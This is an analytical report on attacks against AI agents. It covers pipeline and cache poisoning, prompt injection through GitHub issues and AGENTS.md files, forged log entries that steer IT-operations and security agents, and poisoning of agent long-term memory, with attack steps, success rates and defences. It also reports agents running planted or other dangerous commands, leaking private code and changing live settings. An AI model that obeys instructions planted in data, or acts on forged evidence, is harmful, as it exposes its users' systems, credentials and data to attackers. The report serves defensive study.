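Pipelines can fail in this way without an AI agent. In May 2026, attackers used a shared cache to steal a publishing key from the software project TanStack as its pipeline created the key. They then distributed malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). TanStack's explanation mentions no AI agent.

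The TanStack theft also shows a limit of one of Cline's repairs. Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm keys, and each release now carries a signed record of the workflow and source code that produced it. A short-lived key stolen in January would have expired by 17 February, but TanStack's attackers took theirs while it was still valid. The signed record would not stop such an attack either, because it shows only which pipeline built a release, and a compromised pipeline can produce a genuine record. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious releases of another npm package, all with valid records. Cline's decision to remove the cache from its release workflows was therefore at least as important as the new keys and records.

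### GitLost: a leak without command access

Cline says that any future triage agent will have read-only access and no way to run commands. An attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents in build pipelines, shows what can still go wrong.

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an agent that read issues in a public repository and posted replies. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team at Noma Security opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. When an automatic rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but after repeated attempts the team got the model to comply by adding a single word.

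The demonstration took place in repositories that Noma controlled, so no outside company lost data. The attack needed only the agent's normal tools. The agent had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, since it could read private files, took in text from strangers and could post publicly. Read-only access to the private repository did not prevent the leak, because the attacker only needed the agent to read from it.

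Reports differ on whether GitHub has fixed the flaw. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that no code fix existed. In August, Cross (2026) wrote in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* that GitHub had patched it, but did not say how. Companies can remove the danger themselves by denying private repository access to any agent that answers the public.

More companies now have to make that choice. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026, including on its free plan, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub advertises it for tasks including issue triage, the job Cline had given its agent.

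### Codex: the same route through a sandbox

In November 2026 two researchers at the security firm Depi described a similar way to compromise releases of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI used an agent to suggest labels for new issues in the Codex repository. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, say that a prompt injection let them run code inside the agent's sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent's actions. They then broke out of the sandbox and poisoned a cache. This gave them control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. They did not release a malicious version, and OpenAI allowed them to publish their account.

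OpenAI's sandbox added a layer of protection that Cline's workflow lacked, so the researchers had to find an additional flaw. Depi sells software that looks for such attack routes and has an interest in making them sound alarming. Even so, the Codex case makes it hard to attribute Clinejection to a small company's inexperience. Depi's own customers had thought the original warning about Codex was a false alarm.

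### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

A company can also be exposed even if it runs no agent that answers strangers. Developers often put a text file named AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work on it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents trust this file by design. NVIDIA's researchers used a malicious software component to write such a file and redirect OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk, because anyone who can plant a malicious component can already run code.

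That reply does not cover a case that the firm Forever Security reported in October 2026. Its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package, and its researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer used a harmless file to confirm that a web page can save a file there without a click. An operating system normally requires confirmation before it runs a downloaded program, but it has no reason to require this for plain text.

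Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that when the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it followed the planted file in over 90% of attempts. Codex installed the package and changed its own settings, which then applied to every later session on that computer. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malware. Codex refused a short request to install the package, but the real file placed the request within 13 KB of dull engineering guidelines. The attack also required Codex to trust the folder already, which it does once the user has worked there.

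For Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic to a server they controlled and captured the user's login token. This attack worked about 50% of the time. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two success rates are not directly comparable because the files and goals were different.

Forever Security's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as intended. This is too generous to the vendors, who could require approval for instruction files from the web, much as operating systems do for programs. Still, better resistance to prompt injection would not solve the problem the researchers identify. Claude should have ignored instructions in an issue title, but agents are supposed to take instructions from an instruction file. To reject a bad one,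 the agent has to know who put it there. The researchers advise developers never to start agents in the Downloads folder, but about half of Forever's customers had done so at least occasionally.

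## False logs and error messages that mislead IT operations agents

Companies now let agents read server logs to find out why a service has failed and how to repair it. Outsiders can also write to these logs, often just by sending a request that fails. Yet the logs look like plain facts recorded by the company's own machines, unlike an AGENTS.md file, which is openly a set of instructions.

### From alert to repair

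Operations agents work from telemetry: logs (text records of events), metrics (measurements over time, such as errors per minute) and traces (records of one request's path through the company's services). *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that slows down after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries on the telemetry and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. The change should then pass policy checks and reach a small part of the system first, so that the company can undo it. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that also change systems.

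*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of attacks on such agents (AIOps is short for "AI for IT operations"). In a sample run without an attacker, an alert about "page not found" errors starts the agent. The agent lists the running services, reads logs and traces, checks the firewall rules and concludes that one service has the wrong port setting. It then sends this diagnosis and a proposed repair to an engineer or to a second agent that carries out the repair.

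Software usually records a failed request along with its contents so that engineers can work out what went wrong. If someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, the log may contain that username. If they request a missing page, it may contain the address they typed and the browser name sent with the request. The sender chooses all of this text, so the attacker can be any visitor to a public website. Earlier attacks on telemetry, such as feeding false readings to network-defence agents, assumed an intruder already inside the network.

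### A planted cause with a matching remedy

Pasquini and colleagues automated the attack:

1. The attacker scans the public site to learn what software it runs, and lists the pages and forms that accept input.
2. The attacker writes a short text that gives a plausible cause for the errors to come and a matching repair. The repair would make the system less secure.
3. A program sends malformed requests with this text in every field it can change. Some of them fail, and the application records the text.
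4. The failures set off an alert. The agent reads the logs, finds a ready-made explanation and proposes the repair.

In one run, the attacker planted text that attributed the errors to a web server's lack of support for current encryption and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker would control. The agent adopted this explanation and the recommended fix. It also looked up the server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen accurate details that outsiders do not normally know.

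The researchers tested three applications from a standard benchmark: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They tested each application with two agent designs (ReAct and Flash), two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with a known flaw, and weakening a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials, and the attack's average success rate was 90%.

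The attack worked 97% of the time on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, where an attacker could write only to traces and URL encoding garbled the text. It succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). It also worked when the agent ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination.

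An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent proposed the attacker's repair. In a company where an engineer approves every repair, the damage would depend on whether the engineer rejected the bad ones.

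### False facts and false instructions

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, the kind that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions or play a character without rules. They attached a harmful repair to each and tested them on the combination that had looked easiest to attack. None worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of runs and ignored it in another 43%. Changing the opening from a plausible explanation to an order was enough to make the attack fail.

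A false instruction tries to give the agent a new task, while a false fact corrupts the evidence it uses for its existing one. The text in this study combined a false cause with a recommended repair, but an attacker could leave out the recommendation. For example, the logs could contain a convincing but false report that a service has been crashing since its latest security update. An agent that removed the update would be doing what the company asked, and a filter that looks for commands would find none. The study did not test false facts on their own, so we can't infer from its 90% success rate how often they would work.

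A careful agent would have to ask who could have written the evidence. Let $c$ be a possible cause and $e$ a log entry that points to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(c\mid e)}{P(\text{not }c\mid e)}=\frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not }c)}\times\frac{P(e\mid c)}{P(e\mid \text{not }c)} .$$

Suppose a faulty update causes 2% of outages, and a certain log entry appears in 50% of those outages but only 1% of others. Finding the entry raises the probability of a faulty update from 2% to about 50%. If attackers plant the same entry in a tenth of all outages, whatever the cause, it appears in 55% of outages with a faulty update and 10.9% of the rest, and finding it raises the probability only to about 9%. The entry is worded identically in both cases, so an agent can't make this correction by reading it more closely. The agent needs to know which parts of the entry an outsider controls.

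### Removing what outsiders wrote

Two existing detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the planted text, and a third, the research detector DataSentinel, caught 15%. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

Before deploying the agent, the company runs the attack program on its own application with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. It then searches all its telemetry for the marker to find the fields that visitors can fill. A language model writes a template for each kind of entry affected, and the researchers advise checking the templates by hand. From then on, the shield replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders, such as a numbered username, but engineers can still read the originals. The same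 value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that forty failed logins used one name.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded.

The shield had little measured effect on ordinary troubleshooting. The Flash agent attempted 12 tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But these tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port and an unregistered database user, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what visitors typed. If an unusual character in a product search crashed the online shop, the placeholder would hide the best clue. Pasquini and colleagues argue that visitors' text rarely matters for diagnosis. That may well be true, but their benchmark covers too few kinds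 of fault to show it.

The shield also depends on a thorough setup. It can miss an entry that the marker test never triggered, or one with no regular structure. The researchers tested it by rerunning their original attacks and did not design new ones to get around it. The shield leaves the errors themselves in the logs because they really happened, so an attacker can still cause errors but can no longer explain them to the agent.

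Companies can also make a bad diagnosis easier to trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there.

### LogJack: commands in cloud logs

Pasquini and colleagues tested two models from one company, while *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models from seven companies. The LogJack test set has 42 texts, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. The texts are placed in five kinds of records on Amazon's cloud: application logs, stored error reports, software build output, account activity records, and logs from small on-demand programs.

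The attack texts contain actual commands, usually presented as the official fix for an error. Some commands would give an account more rights, while others would leak data or run the attacker's code. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged. The "active" prompt allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added an instruction to report findings and not carry out any fixes. Each model received every text five times under each prompt, which makes 160 attack trials per prompt.

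| Model | Planted command, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Planted command, passive prompt | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
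| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first column counts only trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. By that measure Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never hijacked, but it tried a different dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. It recognised an injection in 72% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once spotted a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address and ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system.

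Llama's 86.2% is harder to interpret because, as the last column shows, Llama also tried something dangerous in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs described old incidents and the repairs that had already ended them. A model that treats any repair in a log as an order is a hazard even without an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands at about the same rate with and without an attack, so only the exact matches are good evidence that the attack affected it.

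Presentation also mattered here. In all five trials, GPT-4o resisted a crude text that claimed to override the system but obeyed one that cited a made-up company procedure. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the solution.

The passive prompt stopped nearly all the attacks on every model except Llama. It is an easy precaution for a company that only wants a diagnosis, but it doesn't prevent Pasquini and colleagues' attack, because the agent can still recommend the harmful repair to an engineer. Shah also suggests limiting the agent's tools, having a person confirm changes, and checking commands before they run. Confirmation by a person offers less protection if the agent has already added real version numbers to the false diagnosis.

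Microsoft's commercial filter on incoming text caught one of the 32 attack texts, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier from Protect AI caught one and raised one false alarm. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. Shah reports that the filters did recognise the same texts when they appeared without timestamps, service names and other log formatting around them. Google responded to his report by saying that bypasses of safety guardrails were outside the scope of its reward programme.

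Shah wrote all the attack texts himself and used simple text patterns to identify dangerous commands. His test agents could request any command, but he notes that real ones may have narrower tools. These limitations make the models' ranking in April 2026 less informative than how widely their results varied. Two companies could deploy the same debugging agent with different models and face very different risks.

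### Assistants that read security logs

Security teams use language models to sort alerts and summarise incidents. It is even easier for an attacker to get text into security logs, because these logs are meant to record what attackers send. One web request can carry both the break-in attempt and text meant to make the model overlook it.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that had no tools and could only give its opinion. They tried four kinds of planted text on three tasks, each with four levels of protection, for 48 conditions in all. Every condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. The model had to label an entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The table gives the attack success rate with no protection and then with the strongest, which marked log fields as untrusted and forced the answer into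 a fixed form:

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim to be a security administrator | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Forged end of the log, followed by a fake verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct orders never changed a label, although they affected up to 15% of summaries under one of the intermediate protections. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, which was based on earlier research, had predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time on unprotected labels. A company that tests its assistant only with "ignore your instructions" will probably conclude that it is safe, and LogJack and the AIOps study suggest the same is true for operations agents.

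Summarising was the most vulnerable task because the model decides what to mention. Under the forged verdict, it left the attack out, softened the description or concluded that no action was needed. It almost never explicitly called an attack harmless, so software that scans summaries for the word "benign" would miss nearly all the failures. Poor summarising is unlikely to explain the 96%, since the same model made no such mistakes when the planted text merely looked encoded.

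Adding defenses did not always help. When logs contained false claims of authority, marking the log fields as untrusted cut the rate of wrong labels from 68% to 15%, but also requiring the answer in a fixed format raised it to 33%. The format restriction applies after the model has read the claim, so it cannot undo the claim's influence. These results come from one small model and artificial logs, and the exact percentages may not hold for larger systems.

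### Alibaba Cloud's error responses

All the attackers described so far wrote to a company's records from outside the company. In December 2026, text that manipulated agents came from the cloud provider the agents were working with.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer in China who was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent. After about an hour of normal use, some of his queries began to fail, returning 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent instead of the usual answers. According to the text, the service required more information about the client: the computer's login name, the email address the developer used for his code, the public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's model, task, operating instructions and tools. The developer did not send this information,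 none of which was needed for his queries about servers and bills.

Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the responses. It said that frequent calls through an agent had triggered an anti-abuse system, which blocked the requests and asked for details to help distinguish attackers from ordinary users. It said it used the details only for security. It also said that it would now take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer deliver them as prompts.

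The developer had checked the connection, which had a valid Alibaba certificate, and found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a Chinese report on the case, adds that he got the same text from a different program, provided it identified itself with exactly the same string as Alibaba's tool. When he changed the version number in that string, he got normal answers again.

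These tests are consistent with the company's admission, but they come from one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the text with a single request. His earlier heavy use may explain the difference. Nobody has shown that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any.

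The company already had an open way to recognise agents. According to Alibaba Cloud's help page *AI Mode*, users can turn on a setting that labels their requests as coming from an agent, and the company uses these labels for troubleshooting and statistics. No evidence connects this setting to the December responses.

This case is difficult for defences that sort text by its source. A certificate confirms who sent a response but doesn't show that an agent should follow the instructions in it. AIOpsShield would probably have let the text through, because it treats only the fields that visitors can fill in as untrusted. The request was also falsely worded as a technical requirement of the service, which gave an agent trying to complete its query an obvious reason to comply.

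### Using up an agent's time

An attacker may be content to keep the agent busy. This is an attack on availability, and the agent loop makes it cheap. In a typical loop the software sends the model the whole context again in every round. If each round adds about $L$ tokens, a run of $n$ rounds makes the model read

$$L(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{L\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. In the scheduled runs described earlier, the Flash agent needed about 12 rounds on the social network, and the researchers stopped it after 35. Stretching a run from 12 rounds to 35 raises the total from $78L$ to $630L$, about eight times as much reading for three times as many rounds. Planted text can also lengthen a single round, for example by setting a model that reasons before answering a long and irrelevant puzzle.

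AgentDoS is a testing tool that looks for ways to exhaust an agent's resources. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the tool found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents.

Defenders can use the same weakness against attacking agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a method called Cloak, Honey, Trap that leaves misleading material on a company's own systems for these agents to find. The agents follow false leads, use up their token budget and report wrong findings to their operators.

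A limit on rounds caps the bill, but an agent that reaches the limit stops without a diagnosis, which matters most during a real outage. In Pasquini and colleagues' setup, more than 100 errors within a minute started the agent, and anyone could cause that many with a short burst of web requests. A company can restrict how often an alert may start the agent, but a real failure might then have to wait because a false one came first.

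## Planted records in an agent's long-term memory

Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of notes about people, preferences and past tasks that carries over from one session (a single task or conversation) to the next. An attacker who plants one false note in this store may be able to mislead the agent in later sessions without doing anything else. A false log entry, by contrast, can mislead an operations agent only while the agent is reading that log.

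### Write, retrieve, use

At the end of a session, the agent's software writes something about it to memory. When the next request arrives, the software retrieves notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context, and the model uses them to choose its actions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, expresses the first two steps as

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t).$$

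Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the full record of that session, $x_t$ is the user's request and $c_t$ is the set of retrieved notes. The functions $U$ and $\rho$ are the methods a given system uses to write to memory and retrieve from it. The benchmark's attacker can change what a tool returns in one session, but not the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

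A planted note has to survive all three steps, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

Most memory systems use cosine similarity between embeddings to select what to retrieve, the method Ravia assumed for Copilot's search. Suppose the dishonest supplier mentions in passing in its offer that a rival, Northgate, has a new bank account, and the purchasing agent records this. This example uses two dimensions, one for how much a text is about payment and one for how much it is about delivery, though real embeddings have hundreds. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product.

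| Note in memory | Embedding | Similarity to a payment question, (1, 0) | Similarity to a delivery question, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: Northgate has a new bank account | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Honest: Northgate's invoices fall due after 30 days | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Honest: Northgate delivers on Tuesdays | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

If the software retrieves the two closest notes, the planted note ranks first for payment questions and never appears for delivery questions. Someone who tested the agent only on deliveries would find nothing wrong.

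Accurate notes on the same topic make the attack harder. If the memory also held a note with Northgate's real account number at about (0.98, 0.20), that note would rank first for payment questions. The model would then receive two conflicting account numbers and have to choose between them. With a second accurate note equally close to the question, the planted note would no longer be retrieved.

### AgentPoison: writing to the store directly

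*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with a great deal of access, who could add records directly to the memory store and had the parameters of an embedding model. The attacker aimed to create a backdoor that a trigger in the user's request would activate. Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, it required no training.

The researchers used a gradient-guided token search to find a trigger that moves any text containing it into a tight cluster, far from all legitimate records. In the two-dimensional example, the trigger would move both the question and the planted note to an empty part of the map. The planted note would then be the closest match to the question, whatever the question was about.

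Researchers tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages and a hospital-records agent with 700 past cases. They planted between 2 and 20 records in each. In 81.2% of requests containing the trigger, every record the agent retrieved was planted, and in 62.6% the intended harm followed, such as a collision. Their paper's abstract claims an attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of harm. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74%.

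### MINJA: only talking to the agent

The attacker in MINJA is an ordinary user. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that all users share one memory, and tried to make an agent confuse one thing with another, such as patient A with patient B:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
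2. The agent accepts the claim and answers with B's data. The software stores the question and the agent's reasoning as an example for later use.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the added claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers and keeps making the switch.
4. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A, each answered with B's data. A real question about A retrieves them.

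The attack targeted a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and the agents mishandled 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The mishandling rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 98.9% on the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on other questions fell by less than 2%, except on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where it fell 10 points.

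The memories in these tests were small. The hospital agent started with four honest records and the other two agents with none. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, as one would expect from the example with Northgate's real account. It stayed above 80% on another hospital database and for the shopping agent.

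### InjecMEM: a single message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one message, whereas MINJA takes many. The attacker knows nothing about the memory software but has the parameters of the agent's language model. They aim to make the agent give a fixed answer to any later question on a chosen topic, such as health.

The message has two parts. A long passage mentions many symptoms, diseases and treatments, so that it resembles most questions about health. A short optimised string then makes the model produce the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker can't know which other notes will surround the string, so the researchers optimised it for many simulated contexts and positions at once. Ordinary GCG, optimised for a single layout, never worked.

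On MemoryOS, a system with short-, medium- and long-term stores, the agent retrieved the planted message 46.5% of the time and gave the attacker's chosen answer in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. The overall success rate on another system, MemGPT, was 18.1%. The attack had little effect on answers to questions on other topics.

Retrieval also became less reliable as the memory grew. The agent retrieved the message for 61% of first questions on the chosen topic, but only 35% across the first 50. A string optimised on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model never worked on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Optimising on two sizes together raised the success rate among cases where the agent had retrieved the message to 37% and 64% on these versions.

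### MemPoison: getting past selective storage

Tian and colleagues designed their attack for systems that store conversations word for word. Many newer systems instead use a language model to extract a few facts, reword them and discard the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemPoison* how this can disable a planted record that relies on a trigger. The system may drop the trigger as meaningless, store it separately from the false claim, or reword it so that it no longer matches.

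One attack puts the trigger and the claim into a sentence in which each depends on the other. It also makes the trigger look like a proper name, because language models usually leave names unchanged when they reword text. The attacker needs an open embedding model to practise on, and either one conversational turn with the agent or a document that the agent will read.

The researchers tested this attack and the older ones on personal, medical and financial agents with 2,000 honest notes each. The table gives the range of success rates across the three agents:

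| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store that keeps text word for word | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

On the three selective systems, agents attacked with MemPoison stayed within 4 points of the unattacked agents' accuracy on normal questions. MINJA was easier to notice because it cut the personal agent's accuracy on the plain store from 93% to 46%.

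AgentPoison's near-zero results on LangMem and Mem0 are probably too low to be explained by poor tuning, and the failures fit the way these systems rewrite text. Tuning is still a concern because Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival attack as carefully as their own.

The team also tested Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent, through its normal chat window. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. It rarely worked on Claude because Claude rarely stored the planted claim. In a separate test, where other software wrote the memory notes and Claude only answered from them, the attack worked 88% of the time. Claude was much more likely to reject the claim on first receiving it than after it had been stored in memory.

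### Memories planted by email

An outsider who can't talk to a company's agent may still be able to plant a false record in its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests an attack called GhostWriter, in which the attacker only sends an employee an email or a calendar invitation. In the paper's example, the email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the employee later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

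An ordinary request from the user retrieves the planted note, so the attack does not need a trigger. Torres and colleagues tested 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after filling each agent's memory with a simulated working week. The agents stored about 98% of the planted notes, and the researchers report an average activation rate of about 60%. The least vulnerable design was ExpeL (28% to 63%, depending on the model), which treats memories as examples of past tasks rather than as facts.

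Wording strongly affected detection, as it did with false logs. A detector based on GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the planted messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested the agents OpenClaw and Hermes against six kinds of attack hidden in content such as web pages, files and emails. Both agents ran on the same open-weight model. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted material and later acted on 17% of what it had stored. Hermes stored 67% and acted on 65% of that. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

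Hermes stores notes more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved memory into every new session, so a planted note does not have to outrank other notes in a search. OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the model searches for them. Hermes also condenses long sessions into notes, and a claim that appears several times looks important. Attacks that used repetition got their claim into Hermes's memory 85% of the time. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

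### Security against usefulness

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, which checks notes before the agent stores them and again when it retrieves them. It comes in three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each note from 0 to 1 for the trustworthiness of its origin ($o$), its reliability ($r$), its future usefulness ($u$) and its type ($t$). The software then calculates

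$$\text{value}=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad \text{risk}=t(1-o),$$

and stores the note if its value is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has $t=1$, so an instruction from an untrusted email, with $o=0.2$, has a risk of 0.8 and is refused. But contact information has $t=0.1$, so a changed address can never have a risk above 0.1, even if it comes from a complete stranger. The rule can reject a false address only if its value is too low, because the note seems unreliable, of little use or both. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level still let in at least 70% of the planted notes.

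At the strictest level, one model scores each note on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and a second model checks for signs that the note manipulated the first. This level let in 15% of planted notes on average with the three commercial models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the required format. Adding the check at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the commercial models and to 20% for Llama.

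The defence made the agent only slightly less useful. With the A-Mem design, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. However, Torres and colleagues measured this on their own simulated week, and their attackers did not know about the defence. A purchasing department might see a larger drop in usefulness, because honest suppliers do change their bank accounts, and an email announcing a real change can look just like a fake one.

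General text filters did worse. Wang and colleagues tried discarding notes with unusual wording. The strictest filter cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on normal questions fell to 71%, compared with 86% under the loosest filter. Even with every note and question reworded, the attack still worked 77% to 89% of the time.

### Were the early attacks realistic?

Outsiders cannot normally write to a company's memory store or make an employee type a strange trigger, and many agents keep each user's memory separate. Torres and colleagues call the assumptions behind AgentPoison and MINJA impractical for such reasons. Chen and colleagues had argued that some agents draw on sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, and Dong and colleagues had argued that shared memory is common. Wang and colleagues give a more recent example, an assistant that serves everyone in a Slack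 channel and remembers what they say.

The objection is mostly right about these two attacks, because they depend on access that few outsiders have and nearly failed on LangMem and Mem0 even when Wang and colleagues provided a way in. InjecMEM needs only one message, but it requires access to the language model's parameters, which rules out most commercial models.

MemPoison answers the part of the objection about selective storage, but the attack still needs a trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the trigger in a web page or document that the agent will read later. An attacker who can do that could often plant an instruction there directly, although an instruction would attract more suspicion than a strange name used as a trigger.

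GhostWriter and the attacks in Dash and colleagues' study take a more realistic route. They don't need access to the memory store, shared memory, a trigger or model parameters. They rely on the agent remembering useful facts from the material it reads, as its designers intended. The tests were still simulations, and Dash and colleagues supplied some of the planted material as labelled text in the prompt instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The success rate for OpenClaw was 5%, so a realistic route does not guarantee a high success rate.

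### Finding and removing a planted note

After an ordinary prompt injection, an investigator can find the attacker's text in the agent's context at the moment of the harmful action. If the attack went through memory, that context instead contains the user's normal request and a short note that looks like the agent's own knowledge. The email that planted the note may have arrived weeks earlier, and according to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to record where each note came from.

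It is still unclear how long a planted note lasts in practice. Dash and colleagues tested planted notes in a later session. Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 rounds of normal conversation, during which the software merged, updated or forgot notes, and MemPoison still worked at least 90% of the time afterward. Neither test covered weeks of real use in a company.

Deleting the original email does not delete the note made from it. In *MemoryDojo*'s notation, the email was part of $\tau_t$, and the note remains once the software has computed $M_t$ from it. Tian and colleagues likewise point out that repairing a compromised tool does not remove the records it planted.

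The false claim can also spread. If the agent sends a message to the wrong address, the record of that session may produce a second note that looks like the agent's own experience. Hermes also turns completed tasks into reusable procedures, which it revises as it uses them. Dash and colleagues warn that Hermes treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions can build on a planted step.

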